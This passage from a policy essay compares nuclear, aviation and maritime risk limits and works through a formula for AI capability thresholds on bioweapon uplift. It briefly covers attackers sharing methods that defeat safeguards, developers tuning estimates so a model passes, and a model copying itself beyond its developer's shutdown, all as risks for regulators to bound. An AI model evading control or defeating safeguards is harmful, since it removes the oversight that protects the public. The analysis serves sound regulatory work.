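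American nuclear regulators had to decide how safe reactors should be, which is a more political question. In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public but left the regulators to decide what that meant. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2025, officials long judged reactors safe without directly addressing "how safe is safe enough?" After the Three Mile Island accident, the Commission's expert advisory committee drew up trial numbers, and the nuclear industry made its own proposals.

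The committee compared nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It proposed treating a nuclear plant as unacceptable if it caused more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and set a goal of fewer than two. The NRC history calls setting such criteria a "predominantly social and political task", even though technical experts made the first attempt.

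The Commission consulted the public, issued a policy statement in 1983, evaluated it for two years and adopted the final goals in 1986. Many industry commenters wanted to let a reactor add 1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, but the Commission kept the limit at 0.1%. Americans' risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the industry's limit would have allowed an added risk of 1 in 200,000 a year, and the Commission's allowed 1 in 2 million. Experts supplied estimates and comparisons, companies and citizens commented, and a public body chose the limit, which is close to the division of decisions that Koessler and colleagues propose for AI.

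Koessler and colleagues take Britain's two limits on the annual risk of death, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014, revised 2020). If the risk lies between them, an operator must keep reducing it until the cost of further precautions would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This gives companies a reason to improve safety even after they have met the upper limit.

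ONR describes its numerical targets for accidents as reference levels, not legal limits, and traces them to government policy statements and arguments at public inquiries. The inspector at one of these inquiries, held in the 1980s into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the safety authorities publish guidelines on tolerable risk for public discussion. The targets are also open to revision, and ONR has put a new edition of its principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), out for consultation.

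### Why a regulator cannot simply copy a number

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators usually decide on a tolerable risk by looking at the risks people already accept, such as driving, by copying another industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied another industry, and many have settled on the same limit for one person's risk of death, 1 in a million a year, which makes that figure look like a natural choice for AI.

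However, the same individual risk leads to far more expected deaths when nearly everyone is exposed. If 10,000 people live near a reactor and each faces a 1 in a million risk of death a year, that comes to 0.01 expected deaths a year. For a pandemic that threatens all 8 billion people, it comes to 8,000.

Limits on accidents that kill many people at once would suit AI better, but regulators disagree widely about them. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, in which the acceptable yearly odds of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss authority considers even 1 in a billion unacceptable, which is a thousandth of the risk the British one accepts.

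A regulator that promised to "copy other industries" could therefore choose from limits that differ by a factor of 100,000, so whoever picked the industry would in effect pick the tolerated risk. Part of the difference may reflect the benefits of each activity or the cost of making it safer, but those reasons do not automatically apply to AI.

Regulators also differ in how much more weight they give one large accident than many small ones. The American committee proposed counting 1,000 early deaths in a single accident as roughly 4,000 (1,000^1.2). The Dutch nuclear limit is far stricter on large accidents. It allows yearly odds of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people but only 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000, so an accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 10,000 times rarer. Extended to a pandemic with a million deaths, the Dutch formula would allow yearly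 odds of 1 in a quadrillion (10^-15), which nobody could verify for an AI model.

Weighing costs and benefits directly avoids copying a threshold, but the benefits are hard to measure. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, and they measured that benefit by company revenues. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss much of the value of AI, because a scientific discovery may help millions of people without adding much to the developer's revenue. The calculation could still help a regulator compare options, but somebody would have to judge how much the benefits without a price are worth.

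### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that N groups a year try to release a dangerous pathogen. Each succeeds with probability p0 without the model and p1 with it. Safeguards prevent a share s of the groups from using the model, and those groups carry on without it, so their chance of success stays at p0. The added yearly risk is:

**Added risk = N × (1 − s) × (p1 − p0)**

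This is strictly the expected number of additional attacks, but when the number is small, it is almost the same as the chance of one. For the earlier case of ten groups, each with a 0.1% chance of success without the model, the table shows how much a model may help them under different limits.

| Tolerated added risk per year | Share stopped by safeguards | Highest permitted chance with the model | Permitted increase |
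|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0% | 0.2% | 100% (a doubling) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.101% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.2% | 100% (a doubling) |

In the middle row, dividing the tolerated risk of 0.0001 among ten groups leaves 0.00001 for each, or 1% of the original 0.001 chance of success. If safeguards stop 99% of the groups, an average of 0.1 groups a year get through, so the model can double the chance of success under the same strict limit. A developer that publishes only "our threshold is a doubling" might therefore have a lax limit and no safeguards, or a limit a hundred times stricter and very good safeguards.

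Testers could not measure a 1% increase directly. A trial would need about 157 million people in each group to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.101% under common statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level). Detecting even a doubling would require about 23,000 people in each group, while Active Site's laboratory trial had 153 participants in total. Testers must therefore estimate p1 from easier tasks and expert judgment.

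Safeguards are easier to test. If 300 typical attempts to get dangerous help all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that the safeguards stop at least 99% of such attempts (0.99^300 is about 0.05). But real attackers look for methods the testers did not try, and they can share any that work. One widely shared method could reduce the proportion of attempts stopped from 99% to almost zero in a day.

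### Who would supply each number?

Koessler and colleagues observe that companies and governments each hold part of the information needed, so neither can do the whole calculation alone. The table shows who is best placed to supply each number.

| Number | Who would supply it | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated risk | A legislature or regulator, after citizens have stated what they would accept | Voters, and courts where the law allows |
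| N, the number of attempts | Intelligence and police agencies | Outside experts with security clearance |
| p0, the chance without the model | Independent specialists | Other specialists, using trials and past cases |
| p1, the chance with the model | The developer, from tests without safeguards | Outside evaluators who repeat the tests |
| s, the share stopped | The developer, which designs the safeguards | Third-party auditors, and testers who try to defeat the safeguards |

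The developer could then calculate a capability threshold and submit it for approval. It would do a lot of technical work but have no control over the tolerated risk. The formula does not determine which harms count or who declares that a model has crossed the threshold, so those decisions would need to be assigned separately.

The regulator would also have to decide whether its limit applied to each model, each company or the whole industry. If five companies each reached a limit of 1 in 10,000, their combined risk would be 1 in 2,000. The officials who certified Concorde started from a total risk and divided it. American space regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch, but later replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together.

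No AI company can divide a national or global limit on risk among its competitors, which is another reason to have a public body decide how much risk to tolerate. The division would still be contentious. If the five leading companies received the whole allowance, for example, a new competitor could not release anything until they gave some of it up.

### How a developer could bend the result

If a regulator sets the tolerated level of risk, a company can no longer loosen the limit and so has more reason to produce a low risk estimate, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. Small changes to several of the numbers behind that estimate can multiply into a large change in the result.

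Suppose a model really doubles each group's chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.2%, and its safeguards stop 90% of the ten groups. The added risk is 10 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.001, ten times a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the developer reports that the model raises the chance only to 0.15% and that the safeguards stop 98%, the calculated risk is 10 × 0.02 × 0.0005 = 0.0001, and the model passes. The staff who chose those two numbers might sincerely believe them, and neither would look absurd.

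One remedy from Koessler and colleagues is to split the estimate among assessors who cannot see the final answer. For a biological attack, separate people would estimate how much the model helps with planning, acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the pathogen. An assessor who knows only one stage would find it harder to steer the total toward a convenient figure. Regulators could also require outside assessors or, if they had enough qualified staff, make their own estimates.

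On balance, the change is an improvement, because outsiders can use tests to challenge an estimate but not a company's choice of how much risk to tolerate.

### When the number of attackers is unknown or secret

The right capability threshold depends heavily on N, as the earlier examples of pathogen and hospital attacks showed, and intelligence agencies may not know N or may need to keep it secret.

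Regulators could borrow a partial solution from aviation. The FAA publishes standard probabilities for some conditions that no manufacturer controls, such as 1 in 100 per flight-hour for a particular kind of icing. If the FAA has no accepted figure for a condition, a manufacturer must assume the condition will occur or justify a lower probability. An AI regulator could publish a planning figure for the number of groups, set high enough to allow for uncertainty. Every company would use the same number, and nobody would learn exactly what the intelligence agencies knew.

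A fixed N also leaves out any extra attempts that a model may encourage. If a model gives no real help, p1 equals p0 and the formula gives an added risk of zero. But if the model's reputation leads ten more groups a year to attempt an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, they add one expected attack a century. The regulator would need to estimate attempts with and without the model, and it could learn very little about this before a release.

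Experts will also disagree about p1, as the biosecurity forecasters did about outbreaks, and choosing between the experts' median estimate and a more cautious one is a value judgment. Whoever sets the tolerated risk should therefore also specify which estimate to use. Otherwise, the developer will partly decide how much risk to tolerate.

### Harms that resist numbers

The formula suits deliberate attacks that a model makes easier. It works poorly for a model that evades its developer's control, because there may be no outside group whose attempts can be counted. It also works poorly for damage to fundamental rights, where people may agree on what happened but not on how to measure it.

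*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that, until better methods exist, a limit on harms whose severity is hard to measure could describe a scenario and give a number only for its probability. A regulator might set a maximum yearly probability for "a model copies itself to outside computers and its developer cannot shut it down" without converting the scenario into deaths or dollars. This makes the limit easier to write, but someone still has to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

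Another possibility is to set requirements without estimating a probability. The FAA does this for emergency evacuation equipment. Nobody can determine the probability of an evacuation because too many factors can lead to one, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability tests. An AI regulator could likewise require isolated test environments and an independent means of shutting a model down, whatever the developer thought the risk was.

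### Red lines without a calculation

A red line would go further and prohibit a capability or behaviour without any estimate of N, p1 or s. For example, society might prohibit any model that can double a novice group's chance of making a pathogen. This would rule out the model in the last row of the worked example, which the formula permits because the safeguards stop 99% of groups.

The better approach depends on how far people trust the developer's 99% figure. If the true share is 90%, the model adds ten times the tolerated risk, which the red line would have prevented. If the developer is right, the red line deprives people of a model that might speed up vaccine research and poses only a risk they had agreed to bear. A red line is therefore most attractive where the harm would be irreversible and nobody can test the safeguards properly.

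Banning a capability outright still requires a value judgment. Someone has to decide that no benefit or safeguard could justify the capability, and that person needs at least as much legitimacy as someone who sets a risk threshold. A developer would have fewer numbers to manipulate, but more reason to manipulate the one remaining test, because a positive result would end the product rather than just add to the cost of its safeguards.

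Aviation combines the two approaches. Alongside its one-in-a-billion figure, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. In the British officials' original version, this principle applied however improbable the failure was. The current guidance is slightly more flexible, allowing exceptions when, for instance, a failure is so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen. The agency, not the manufacturer, decides whether to grant an exception.

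An AI regulator could adapt this rule by requiring more than one safeguard against any catastrophe that a dangerous capability could cause. Two filters that each stop 90% of attempts would together stop 99% if they failed independently (1 − 0.1 × 0.1). If the same tricks defeated both, they would stop only 90%, so testers would have to look for shared weaknesses, as aircraft engineers do. An inspector could check whether a company had followed the rule without knowing how many groups were planning an attack.
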